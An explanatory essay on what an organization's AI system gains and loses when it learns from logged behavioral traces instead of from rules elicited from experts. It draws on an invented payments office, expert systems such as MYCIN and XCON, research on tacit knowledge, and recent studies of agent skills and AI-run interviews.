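# What is lost when an organization's AI learns from logged behavior instead of rules elicited from experts

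## Two ways to teach a machine how an organization works

An organization that wants an AI system to take over part of its work can teach it in two ways. The first is elicitation, in which an interviewer draws out the rules, cues and reasons of the people who do the work well, and a programmer or writer puts the answers into a form the system can use. Builders of expert systems, programs that give advice by applying stored if-then rules, relied on elicitation in the 1970s and 1980s. The second is to have the system learn from behavioral traces, the records people leave as they work, such as log entries, clicks, messages and past decisions. Learning from traces looks easier, since most offices already have years of them, while interviews take up the time of the people who have the least to spare.

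### A payments office

Take an invented payments office that handles 10,000 invoices a year. The company's finance manual has a rule that any purchase over $5,000 needs a second approval. If an interviewer asks the head of payments about it, the answer might go like this:

> Any purchase over $5,000 needs a second person to approve it before we pay. If the supplier bills one order in parts, we add up the parts first. Nobody here should be able to send out that much money alone, by mistake or on purpose.

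The office also keeps an event log, a table of traces. According to RWTH Aachen's *event data*, an introduction for business process analysts, each event refers to a case, an activity and a point in time, and people and costs are optional. This office records the person, the supplier and the amount as well. Here are three rows from one day in March.

| Case | Action | Time | Person | Supplier | Amount |
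|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice 3117 | Approve | 4 March, 10:02 | Clerk A | Northside Furniture | $4,800 |
| Invoice 3118 | Approve | 4 March, 10:03 | Clerk A | Northside Furniture | $4,600 |
| Invoice 3125 | Second approval | 4 March, 15:40 | Manager B | Delta Printing | $7,200 |

The two furniture invoices are one purchase. The office bought $9,400 worth of chairs, and the clerk had the supplier bill them in two parts, each under the limit, so that nobody had to wait for a manager. The rows don't prove this, because two invoices from one furniture firm, a minute apart, could just as well be two orders from two departments.

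The log has a column for the invoice, but none for the purchase or the reason. It also omits the $5,000 figure, though with 10,000 invoices a year, a model could work out fairly closely where second approvals begin. But that would be a limit on invoices, and the head of payments was talking about purchases. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in recordings of screens and keystrokes. The recording shows the path a person took, but not the options they turned down, and usually not the moment of decision.

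In other respects the log is much more detailed than the interview. The head of payments did not mention clerks, furniture or times of day. An analyst with a year of rows could count how often two invoices just under the limit arrive together, measure how long Manager B takes to give a second approval, and check whether the pairs become more common when Manager B is on leave. The head of payments may not know any of this, or may know it and prefer not to tell an interviewer.

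The same is true of real logs. The *BPI Challenge 2019* dataset covers purchase orders at some of the 60 subsidiaries of a multinational paint company operating from the Netherlands, where the process owner had questions about compliance. According to the description that accompanies the data, the invoice value for one class of items should match both the value of the goods received and the value entered when the item was created.

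Sometimes a log does contain a judgment that someone has added. The *OCEL (Object-Centric Event Log) 2.0 Specification* (2024), a standard format for event logs, includes a sample in which the system records an invoice at 9 a.m. and its purchase order at 5 p.m. the same day, although the order should come first. Without a label, a reader would see only two entries eight hours apart, but the sample labels them "maverick buying", a trade term for buying outside the official procedure.

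### Rules, norms, workarounds and errors

The $5,000 limit is a written rule, meaning a requirement that the organization has stated in a policy, manual or contract. The office also has an unwritten norm that nobody pays a relative's firm. A norm is a shared standard, written or not, of what people may or must do, and it can be recognized by the disapproval that follows when someone breaks it. Colleagues would criticize a clerk who paid a brother-in-law's cleaning company, even if the price was fair.

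Billing the chairs in two parts is a workaround, a deliberate departure from the prescribed way of working to get past an obstacle, in this case the wait for a second approver.

Errors are unintended, and they can be systematic or random. If several clerks misread a tax code and enter the wrong rate every time it comes up, the error is systematic. It doesn't cancel out over more invoices, because the clerks all go wrong in the same direction. Random errors, such as typing $4,060 for $4,600, vary from person to person or day to day, so they tend to cancel out over many cases.

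The categories can overlap in practice. If a new clerk insists on a second approval for the chairs and the others grumble about the delay, splitting has become a norm in that office, even though it still breaks the written rule. The log also doesn't record the clerk's intention, which is what separates the workaround from the tax-code mistake. The norm about relatives is even harder to find in the log, because when people follow it there is no payment to record.

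Some of what the clerks know never comes up in an interview either. Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but do not, or cannot, put into words. For example, an experienced clerk may stop at an invoice that looks wrong and only later work out why. Tacit knowledge can also be mundane. *cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Japanese company NEC that learns office work by watching people use a browser, and it lists "who approves what" among the things organizations rarely write down.

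### How the knowledge gets into the model

Rules elicited from experts can be put into an AI system fairly directly. The method in *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs* (2026) starts with expert interviews, in that case about how to draw charts. The developers write the exact rules as code and put the looser guidelines into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model reads before each task. Then they test the result and revise it. In the payments office, the $5,000 limit would go into code, and advice on when to telephone a supplier would go into the prompt.

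With traces there are three ways to proceed, and they differ mainly in where the knowledge ends up.

One way is to train the model on the log. Developers turn each row into an example that pairs the situation the clerk faced with the action the clerk took. The model predicts an action from the situation, and a training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the recorded action more likely next time. This is called imitation learning. After enough rounds, the model can handle invoices that resemble no single past case, and it no longer needs the log to run. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) recommends storage in parameters for jobs like this, where a pattern has to hold across many contexts.

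The drawback is that nobody can look inside the model and find the chair purchases. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares the places where a language model's knowledge can be stored and rates the parameters weakest for auditing and deletion. If the office decides to stop splitting purchases, it cannot simply remove the two rows from a model that has already trained on them. It has to retrain or edit the model and then check that nothing else changed.

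Another way is to leave the parameters alone and let the system look up similar cases while it works. The office keeps its records in a searchable store. When an invoice for desks comes in, the software finds the most similar entries, perhaps the two from Northside Furniture, and adds them to the text the model reads before it decides. An auditor can see which cases the model was given, and once the office deletes a record, later searches will not return it. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* treats raw cases as the most faithful form of storage, since they keep each situation together with what people did about it. But raw cases are long, space in the model's input is limited, and the results depend heavily on whether the search finds the right ones.

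The remaining way is to summarize the traces into written instructions. *Workflow-to-Skill* (2026) calls this "trace-grounded skill induction." A skill is a set of instructions that an AI agent (a system that uses software to carry out a task in many steps) loads when the task calls for it. A separate model reads a batch of records and writes the skill. From the chairs and a few dozen purchases like them, it might write, "If an order comes to more than $5,000, ask the supplier to bill it in parts." A manager who reads that line and is appalled can delete it. This is a large part of the method's appeal to companies. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) lists as advantages that people can inspect a skill's influence and reverse it.

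A summary leaves out details, though, and the model that writes it selects which ones. According to *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces*, the content of a skill depends on which traces the summarizing model receives and whether it has information about which of them succeeded, and a skill can make an agent worse if it includes unnecessary steps or applies a rule too broadly. Han and colleagues warn that "procedures abstract away the evidence that justified them." The line about billing in parts omits the dates, the clerk and the wait for a manager, so a reader who wants to know where it came from has to go back to the log, if the office kept it.

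Clicks and keystrokes need much more interpretation than tidy log rows before anyone can summarize them. In the method of Jiang and colleagues, one model compares the screenshots before and after each click to establish what the click did. Language models then group the clicks into actions, sort the actions into tasks, since people constantly switch between jobs, and propose a goal for each task. In tests on trajectories built from recordings of people at work, the method recovered 74.9% of the steps, against 30.3% for the best rival method. This is good evidence about the steps but not about the goals, which a language model inferred from the activity because the recordings don't show what the person wanted.

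How much detail to keep seems to depend on how many records there are. Oyamada and colleagues had an agent look up records of past runs as it did routine office tasks such as filtering records and filling in forms. The past runs were stored as full traces, scripts of the steps, or abstract summaries. Without them, the agent succeeded about 51% of the time, and using them raised that by up to 10 percentage points. Full traces lowered success by 2 points when the stored runs covered only about a sixth of the task categories, but worked best when coverage was wide. Scripts and summaries gave steadier results across levels of coverage. When the task was ordering from a catalog, 48 scripts raised success from about 75% to about 99%.

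These figures are encouraging for anyone who wants to learn from traces, but a major limitation is that the traces came from successful runs by AI agents standing in for human users. Oyamada and colleagues note that real records would also contain failures, interruptions and detours. A payments office's log, for example, would include split invoices and a misread tax code.

### Both routes in use

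Organizations were using both routes in 2026. Bakal (2026) reports in *Knowledge Activation* that Yahoo had put institutional knowledge into 87 written skills for AI agents and its engineers. In July, a large consulting firm began a trial, registered by Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026) as *Creating AI Coworkers*, in which it planned to invite around 5,000 employees to build AI agents trained on their own knowledge, starting with an intake form. Meta instead set out to record its employees' clicks and keystrokes as training data (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*), but it had suspended the program by September (Business Standard, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*). The COLLEAGUE.SKILL project, mentioned by Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, turns one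 worker's workplace materials into a skill. Some developers combine the two routes. For example, the Shanghai company behind *KUPAS MASTER* (2026) draws on both work records and interviews with practitioners.

A company that has to choose between the two routes, or decide how much of each to pay for, needs to know what a model would learn from each and what it would miss. In the payments office, the model might learn about the purchase limit, the reason for it, the norm about relatives, the split invoices and the wrong tax rate each by one route, by both or by neither. Some of these conflict, so it also matters who the model's principal is, meaning the person or body whose intentions it should serve. The head of payments and Clerk A, for example, would want the next $9,400 order handled differently.

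## Eliciting rules from experts

The head of payments explained the $5,000 limit in a few sentences and gave the reason without being asked. Most experts are harder to interview, and in the 1970s the builders of expert systems made interviewing them an occupation, which they called knowledge engineering. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a Stanford group's book about its medical program MYCIN, credits the term to the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum. Another chapter, *Knowledge Engineering*, defines the central task as the "transfer and transformation" of expertise from some source to a program. The source could be a textbook or a database, but the chapter is mostly about people.

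### From interview to rule

An engineer starts by choosing experts. Working with one is quicker and leaves no disagreements to settle, but a second may remember something the first forgets. In the payments office, the engineer would want Clerk A as well as the head of payments, who knows the policy but may not have handled an invoice for years.

In early interviews, the expert describes the job, its main steps and its vocabulary, which gives the engineer an outline to fill in. Broad questions tend to bring out the official version of the job, though, so the engineer soon moves on to particular cases. Slides from an MIT course advise engineers to do this and to look into any variation they can't explain. If a clerk approves one $4,900 invoice at once and holds another for a day, the engineer asks what was different about the second one.

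In a think-aloud session, the expert works through a case and says whatever comes to mind while the engineer records it. This catches small steps the expert would not think to mention afterwards. In *Expert Mind*, Cervera (2026) proposes combining such sessions with 60- to 90-minute interviews to save the knowledge of energy engineers before they retire. Cervera has no results yet, and concedes that experts who are bad at putting things into words would contribute less.

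An afternoon of ordinary cases may also not include the hard part of the job. The critical decision method uses past incidents instead. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed it in the 1980s, largely through work with fire commanders. The interviewer asks the expert to recount, from start to finish, an incident in which their skill made a difference. Together they put the events on a timeline and mark the points where the expert could have done something else. At each point the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what they wanted to achieve and which other options they considered. Then the interviewer changes a detail and asks whether the decision would change too.

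Suppose a clerk remembers a fraudulent invoice that seemed to come from a regular supplier. The clerk held it because the bank account was new, and called the supplier on the old telephone number, not the one on the invoice. An interviewer asks whether the clerk would have called if the account had been the usual one, and the clerk says no. The interviewer then asks whether the clerk would have called if the invoice had been for $50. The clerk says yes, because a thief might try a small sum first. The clerk probably wouldn't have mentioned this in an overview of the job.

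The engineer now writes an if-then rule: if a supplier's bank account has changed since the last payment, telephone the number on file before paying. The engineer then tests the rule on invoices nobody has discussed and compares the results with the clerk's decisions. Perhaps forty suppliers got new account numbers when two banks merged, and the clerk, who read about the merger, sees no need to call them all. The engineer adds an exception, or learns that the head of payments wants the calls made anyway. Either way, the failure improves the rule, and the MIT slides describe failures as "enormously informative."

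### How MYCIN applied a rule

MYCIN advised doctors on which bacteria might be causing an infection and which antibiotics to give. It had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978, and medical experts who worked with the team supplied their content. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, prints several of them. Rule 37 amounts to this:

> If we don't yet know for certain what the organism is, and it stains gram-negative, is shaped like a rod and grows in oxygen, then there is strong evidence (0.8) that it is one of the Enterobacteriaceae.

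The Gram stain is a laboratory dye test that sorts bacteria into two large groups. The Enterobacteriaceae are a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion.

MYCIN's goal was to decide whether the patient had an organism that needed treatment and, if so, which drug was best. It worked backwards from that goal to the facts it needed. To determine the organism's class, it collected all the rules that could help, including Rule 37, and checked each rule's conditions in order. A stain is a laboratory result, so the program prompted the doctor for it. If the doctor entered "gram-positive", MYCIN rejected Rule 37 and went on to the next rule. If all four of Rule 37's conditions held, it recorded the rule's conclusion with a certainty of 0.8.

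A doctor who was only fairly sure of the stain could type a number up to 10 after the answer. If the doctor typed 8 and had no doubt about the rule's other conditions, MYCIN multiplied 0.8 by the rule's own certainty, also 0.8, and recorded the conclusion with a certainty of 0.64.

The doctor could also type WHY, and MYCIN would display the rule behind its question. A bacteriologist who thought 0.8 was too high could find the number and change it.

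### The bottleneck

A rule like this was easy to program once a doctor had stated it, but getting doctors to state their rules was slow. In 1977 Feigenbaum called this "the bottleneck problem of applied artificial intelligence." Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, wrote that after nearly ten years of knowledge engineering, the systems earning money probably numbered no more than ten. The engineers had believed the experts, who were surprisingly confident that they could state their rules.

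Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh tested whether the bottleneck was equally narrow for every skill and found that it wasn't. The more complex the skill, the smaller the share of it that experts could put into words, and they reached the limit "surprisingly soon" as complexity rose. If the bottleneck had been the same for every skill, builders would always have found the work hard, but they would eventually have succeeded. The finding fits the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. Michie had a stake in the answer, since his laboratory had developed software that works out rules from examples of experts' decisions, and a commercial version was on the market.

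Michie still saw some use in interviews. Experts who could not state a whole rule could easily name the measurements that mattered, though they often included some that later proved unnecessary. By this account, a clerk who can't explain how they spot a bad invoice could still tell an engineer to look at the supplier, the bank account and the person who placed the order.

Developers of AI agents have run into the same difficulty. In *4D-ARE*, Yu and Zhao (2026) describe an agent that had all of a bank's performance data. When a manager asked why one region had completed only 80% of its target, the agent answered with more figures. They concluded that nobody had specified which causes it should consider. But experts who know the causes may not be able to say how they know them. A typical answer, according to Yu and Zhao, is "I just see the pattern." They propose a structured way of asking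 about causes, which has had only a preliminary trial.

### How much experts leave out

Richard Clark, Maura Sullivan and colleagues at the University of Southern California measured how much surgeons leave out when they teach a procedure. For *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills* (2014), Sullivan, Yates and colleagues filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut in the neck that lets a patient breathe. They then interviewed those three and three other surgeons using cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interviews about the decisions and cues behind an action. The researchers drew up a reference list of 46 steps and compared it with what the three filmed experts had said while teaching.

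| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Average share left out while teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

Even when the experts mentioned an action, they often left out how to do it. They explained how for only 13% of the actions on the list.

In the interviews, the experts described an average of 44% of the steps before the interviewer began to prompt them. Prompting raised this to 66%, which still left out about a third of the procedure. This is a good reason to interview several people, since each may leave out different steps.

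Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, found a similar gap with another emergency procedure, inserting a shunt into the artery of the thigh. Surgeons who described it without help left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. The one surgeon the researchers interviewed with cognitive task analysis gave a much fuller account, but a single interview can't show how large the advantage usually is.

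Both studies are small, and teaching a procedure differs from explaining it to an engineer. The true gap could also be larger than the table shows, because the 2014 reference list came from interviews too and would omit any step that all six surgeons forgot. The kind of step that went missing is worrying for anyone building an AI system, because a program can't do much with a list of actions if it lacks the decisions about when to take them.

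### The tetracycline rule

Some of what an expert knows is lost even when the rule is recorded accurately. William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975 and later built GUIDON to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, but the rules turned out to be poor teaching material. As Clancey explained in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, MYCIN could show which rule it was using but could not justify the rule.

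Clancey's main example is the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls knowing what all the words meant but not understanding why the rule was correct. The reason is that tetracycline binds to growing bone and teeth, which permanently discolors the teeth. People don't want discolored teeth, so doctors avoid giving the drug to young children. MYCIN had only the age and the instruction, without the causes that connect them.

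The engineers left out the intermediate steps partly because doctors had trouble supplying them. When Clancey's team asked doctors to justify rules that they believed and followed, the doctors very often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. Clancey's explanation is that the intermediate steps are the same for every patient, so a working doctor doesn't need to go through them.

The reasons behind a rule matter when a case is unusual. Doctors avoid giving tetracycline to young children because it can stain their teeth. If a child has a potentially fatal infection that tetracycline would cure, a doctor who knows the reason for the rule can see that stained teeth are the lesser harm and prescribe the drug. Someone who knows only the rule can't tell that this case should be an exception.

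Something similar has happened in American medicine. Doxycycline, a tetracycline antibiotic, is the most effective treatment for Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne disease that is five times as likely to kill a child as an adult. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, 80% of clinicians in a 2012 survey correctly chose doxycycline for a suspected case in a patient over eight, but only 35% did for a child under eight.

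Since 1970, all tetracyclines have carried a warning about young children's teeth, though The Medical Letter (2016) notes that doxycycline binds less readily to calcium than the others. A short course of doxycycline doesn't seem to stain teeth, and the CDC's *Clinical Care of Rocky Mountain Spotted Fever* recommends it as the first choice at every age. The CDC's *Misperceptions Keep Kids from Getting Lifesaving Treatment for Tickborne Diseases* (2015) suggested that, for this disease, the warning might be doing more harm than good.

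These doctors did have a brief reason for the warning, since the label mentions staining. But to know when to disregard the warning, they also needed to know that staining depends on how strongly the drug binds calcium and how long the child takes it, and to weigh the risk of staining against the risk of death.

Clancey found other reasons hidden in how the rule writers had arranged their conditions. One meningitis rule applies if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition was there to stop the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic, though it looks like medical evidence about the bacteria. Clancey later helped rebuild MYCIN's rules in a form that separates medical evidence from procedural conditions like this one, which took many hours of consultation with the people who had written the rules.

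The same loss could easily happen in the payments office. The head of payments gave the reason for the $5,000 limit, and that reason also applies to the chairs, because splitting the bill lets one person send out $9,400 alone. But if a programmer codes only "invoice over $5,000, ask for second approval," the program will pass both furniture invoices just as Clerk A did. The interview captured the reason, but the code leaves it out. The programmer can easily prevent this by storing the head's explanation next to the code. By 1993 Clancey thought that such a note should also explain what was wrong with the previous version of the rule, so that whoever changes it next knows what it was meant to fix.

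### Half the rules every year

Rules also go out of date. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, used an expert system called XCON to work out which parts each customer's computer needed and how they fitted together. Each new product could require new rules and changes to old ones. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC developed a new rule language so that it could rewrite the system.

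Few offices change as fast as DEC's catalog did, but an organization that budgets for one round of interviews and no updates will still end up with outdated rules. Logs reflect changes sooner. If the payments office raised its limit for second approvals to $7,500, the log would show the change within weeks, while a coded rule would stay at $5,000 until somebody edited it.

### What the engineers counted as knowledge

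Better interviewing can't recover what the interviewer doesn't regard as knowledge. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe began observing expert-system laboratories in 1986 and reported in *Engineering Knowledge* (1993) that the engineers tended to treat knowledge as something that is in one person's head, that the person can state, and that is true everywhere. They gave little weight to knowledge that was tacit or depended on the people and place around it.

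Forsythe noticed that knowledge engineers had the same blind spot when describing their own jobs. They talked about building systems and writing code but mostly left out the meetings, messages and conversations that took up much of their day.

An ethnography of a few laboratories can't show how common this attitude was, but Clancey, who had worked in one, came to a similar view. In the 1993 notes, Clancey compares knowledge engineers to priests who receive the word from experts above and hand it down to ordinary people as commandments. The users of a system had knowledge too, but nobody had thought to ask them for it. Clancey had once labeled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows," but later decided it would have been more accurate to call them the team's representations of what three particular doctors knew.

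In the payments office, an engineer eliciting rules would write down the $5,000 limit but might never hear about the norm against paying relatives. The head of payments could have explained the norm in a sentence, but an expert on invoices doesn't expect to be asked about it.

### Interviews run by language models

Language models can now do the interviewing, which removes much of the cost. An organization that could once afford to interview only three clerks can now interview all of them, including those nobody would consider experts. It is less clear whether clerks will tell a machine as much as they would tell a person, and only a few tests have involved real people.

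Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a chat interview with either a small language model or one of two trained human interviewers. The students described times when they had needed help with their studies. The model's interviews took about as long as the human ones but included more than twice as many questions and collected about 65% more text. The answers were about equally specific, but with so few students the study could have missed a difference of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. The model malfunctioned on the first day, so the researchers discarded those four interviews and revised the system. The result is promising for reducing the cost of interviewing, but students describing their own experiences have an easier task than surgeons describing a decision they make without thinking.

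In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), submissions from 61 of 66 people followed the expected format for a structured summary, and most respondents rated the short interview positively. According to the paper, neither result shows that the summaries are rich or faithful to what people said. It recommends collecting full transcripts where possible.

*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) reports the most discouraging result. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, asking ten open questions about different sides of their psychology and a few follow-ups. Each person then answered 25 dilemmas with no correct answer, and another model tried to predict their choices.

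| What the prediction used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full interview | 40.0% |
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| The most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

An hour of conversation made no reliable difference. Su and colleagues then used another model to look for the cause of the errors. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's actual choice from the alternatives, so the interview had not brought out the evidence the predicting model needed. The same transcripts did help to identify people's personality types.

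The interviewer asked about people in general, not about cases like those in the test, so I would not generalize this result to all elicitation. It does support the old advice to work from specific cases. A clerk can talk for an hour about being careful with money, and the engineer may still not know what the clerk would do with a $4,900 invoice from a new supplier.

*SparkMe* (2026) comes closer to the workplace by testing an AI interviewer on 70 professionals from seven occupations. But the interviewer asked how they used AI tools, which is easier to describe than the judgment their jobs require.

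Other results come only from simulations. *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) tested a chatbot that asks people what they need from new software. In 33 simulated interviews, the chatbot made about as many errors as human interviewers do and drew out a large portion of the requirements.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025), a language-model agent went from employee to employee in an invented company, asking what the columns of a data table meant. It recovered the complete answer in 94.9% of 864 runs, and could often do so without talking to the one specialist who had known everything at the start. But the employees were also language models, and the knowledge consisted of facts that had spread among them, each of which somebody could state when asked. The result is good evidence that an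 agent can find the right person to ask, but weak evidence about tacit knowledge.

A simulation can still be useful if someone checks it against people. Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *InterviewPlayground*, say that most simulations used to test conversational AI have not been checked this way. They tested five AI interviewers on three topics with 450 real participants and compared the results with simulated interviews on the same topics. The average correlation across 12 measures of interview quality was 0.86, high enough to make the simulation a reasonable way to compare interviewers before trying them on staff.

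Each simulated participant answered from a store of 200 written memories, and the researchers could make it forgetful, long-winded or reluctant to share. But because every memory was already in words, none of the participant's knowledge was tacit.

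## Tacit knowledge and what work logs record

Experts can't put everything they know into words, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi tried to explain why. His best-known example, in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), is recognizing a face. Most people can pick out a friend among thousands of strangers but can't say how. Police can draw out some of this knowledge by having a witness choose from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. The likeness may be good, but the witness still can't explain how they matched the nose they remember to the one in the picture.

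Polanyi explains tacit knowledge in terms of attention. People recognize a face by relying on its features while attending to the face as a whole. A pianist who starts attending to their fingers may stumble. Experts use many details without attending to them, so those details are hard to bring up in an interview.

Even when somebody works out the rule behind a skill, it may not be much use. A cyclist who tips to the right steers to the right. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi noted that for a given tilt, the sharpness of the turn should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this formula, and learning it wouldn't keep a beginner upright.

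Applying a rule also takes judgment that the rule doesn't provide. When a supplier splits the bill for one order across several invoices, the head of payments adds them up, but someone has to decide that the invoices belong to the same order. The office could add a rule that invoices from one supplier on one day count as one order, but someone would then have to decide when to make an exception.

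A machine could still learn the skill, because it doesn't need the expert's explanation. Sensors on a bicycle could record its tilt, speed and steering, and a program could learn to steer from the recordings. This is the main attraction of logs for a company whose experts can't explain what they do.

### Wrong reasons, sincerely given

An expert who confidently gives the wrong reason does more harm than one who says "I don't know." In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people explaining their own behavior often pick a plausible cause rather than remember what went on in their minds.

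In one of their experiments, which they presented as a consumer survey, 52 passersby looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewers asked for reasons, and virtually everyone said no when asked directly whether position could have mattered.

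In another of their experiments, students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Cutting the description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the story, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had added to the effect. Students who hadn't read it predicted nearly the same thing. If people give the same explanation whether or not they had the experience, the explanation probably doesn't come from the experience.

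Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had mostly chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also acknowledged that some participants in the stocking study may have suspected the truth and denied it to avoid looking silly. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed because psychologists cited it constantly but no experimental program was continuing the work.

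The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in reply, in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), that people can accurately report whatever they are attending to if they say it as they go and nobody asks them to explain it. Nisbett and Wilson had asked people why only afterwards, so people had to work out an answer. The two views partly overlap, because Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people might do better if someone interrupted them in the middle of a decision and told them to pay attention to it.

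What a clerk says while processing an invoice is therefore more trustworthy than the reasons the clerk gives an hour later. But even those comments will omit influences the clerk never noticed. The shoppers could have thought aloud as they chose without ever mentioning the position of the stockings, while anyone could have found the pattern by counting the sales in a log that recorded position.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

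In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins argues that people use "tacit" for three kinds of knowledge, which he calls relational, somatic and collective. They differ in what they leave behind for a model to learn from.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could say but haven't. They may be keeping it secret, or they may not realize that someone else lacks it. In the early 1970s, Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from published articles alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. In the payments office, all the clerks might know that Delta Printing bills before it delivers. An interviewer who asks about Delta can learn this from a one-sentence answer. A model could also learn it from the log, if the log records deliveries, because the clerks keep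 paying Delta before the goods arrive.

Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body and brain, like the cyclist's balance. Collins didn't consider it especially mysterious, since a machine with different limits might simply follow the formula. The clerk who stops at an invoice that looks wrong probably has some knowledge of this kind. The log records that the clerk held the invoice, and a model can learn to hold similar ones if the data also includes what the clerk reacted to. The model might learn to react to a slightly odd logo if the office keeps scans of its invoices, but it can't learn to react to a caller's nervous voice unless the office records its calls.

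Collective tacit knowledge is held by a community and changes as the community does. Collins's example is riding a bicycle in traffic, where a cyclist has to know when drivers expect to go first and what a glance means, both of which vary from country to country. People learn these conventions by living among others who know them. Collins doubted that a machine could learn them, because nobody knew how to make a machine a member of a society. Language models have since learned many conventions from text, so collective knowledge must leave more traces than one might have expected, at least in communities that write a lot. A small payments office may write so little that the clearest trace of its norm against paying relatives is an angry message to a clerk who broke it.

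### Routines as described and as performed

In 2003, the organizational researchers Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland distinguished two aspects of a routine, which helps explain why interviews and logs produce such different pictures of the same office. The ostensive aspect is the general pattern people have in mind when they talk about the routine, and the performative aspect is what particular people do on particular days. In hiring, one of their examples, anyone at a company can explain that the company attracts applicants, screens them and chooses one, but no two hires go exactly the same way.

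Interviews mainly capture the ostensive aspect of a routine, which is people's general idea of how the work is done. Questions about specific incidents reveal more about how people actually did the work, but only on the occasions they remember, and ordinary days are hard to remember.

A log mainly records the performative aspect of a routine, meaning what people did. It includes every approval, even the ordinary ones nobody would remember. But it doesn't contain the pattern the clerks had in mind, and without that an analyst can't tell a departure from a normal variation. The two furniture invoices look odd only to someone who has been told that the office adds up the parts.

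Feldman and Pentland also argued that the two aspects change each other. People use the general pattern to guide what they do and to account for it afterwards, and if enough of them do something different, the pattern changes. There may also be more than one pattern, since a manager and an applicant can have quite different ideas of how hiring works.

### The photocopier technicians

Some knowledge is in neither the official description nor the record of the work. The anthropologist Julian Orr studied Xerox's photocopier technicians in the 1980s and described their work in *Talking about Machines* (1996). The company gave them manuals that led from an error code through a series of tests to a repair. The manuals worked for the faults their writers had foreseen.

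For the other faults, the technicians relied on stories, which they told each other over meals and in front of broken machines. In one story, a failing component damaged another part of the machine, and the machine then displayed an error code that pointed away from the original fault. Someone who had heard the story would know not to trust that code. No technician knew all the stories, and two technicians facing a strange fault might swap stories until one fitted.

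A service record of such a repair might list the error code, the new part and the hours on site. With enough records, a model could learn that technicians sometimes replace that part when this code appears. But technicians tell stories about a fault because it's rare, so the model may have only a handful of records, and those would leave out the wrong guesses and the reasoning that led to the right one.

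Xerox later built Eureka, a database where technicians wrote tips for one another and colleagues checked them. This suggests that much of what they knew was relational, in Collins's sense. They could write it down once they had a reason to and readers who would understand.

### How an action becomes a row

Work software records only the actions its designers chose to log. If a clerk studies an invoice for ten minutes, asks a colleague about the supplier, calls the supplier and then clicks "Approve," the log records only the click and its time.

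In many kinds of work, whether a record exists depends on someone's judgment. A hospital has a patient's white blood cell count only if a doctor ordered the test. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Patients whose illness constantly threatened their lives had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients, and almost seven times as many days with medication orders. A researcher who keeps only the patients with plenty of data will therefore get an unusually sick group.

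Police records have a similar problem. Trace (2002), in *What is Recorded is Never Simply ‘What Happened’*, discusses a study by the criminologist Merry Morash of which young people get arrest records. Boys with delinquent friends were among the most likely to have one, and girls in all-girl groups were the least likely. The police missed many offenders and had wide discretion over those they found, so the records reflect what officers had learned to look for as well as what the young people had done.

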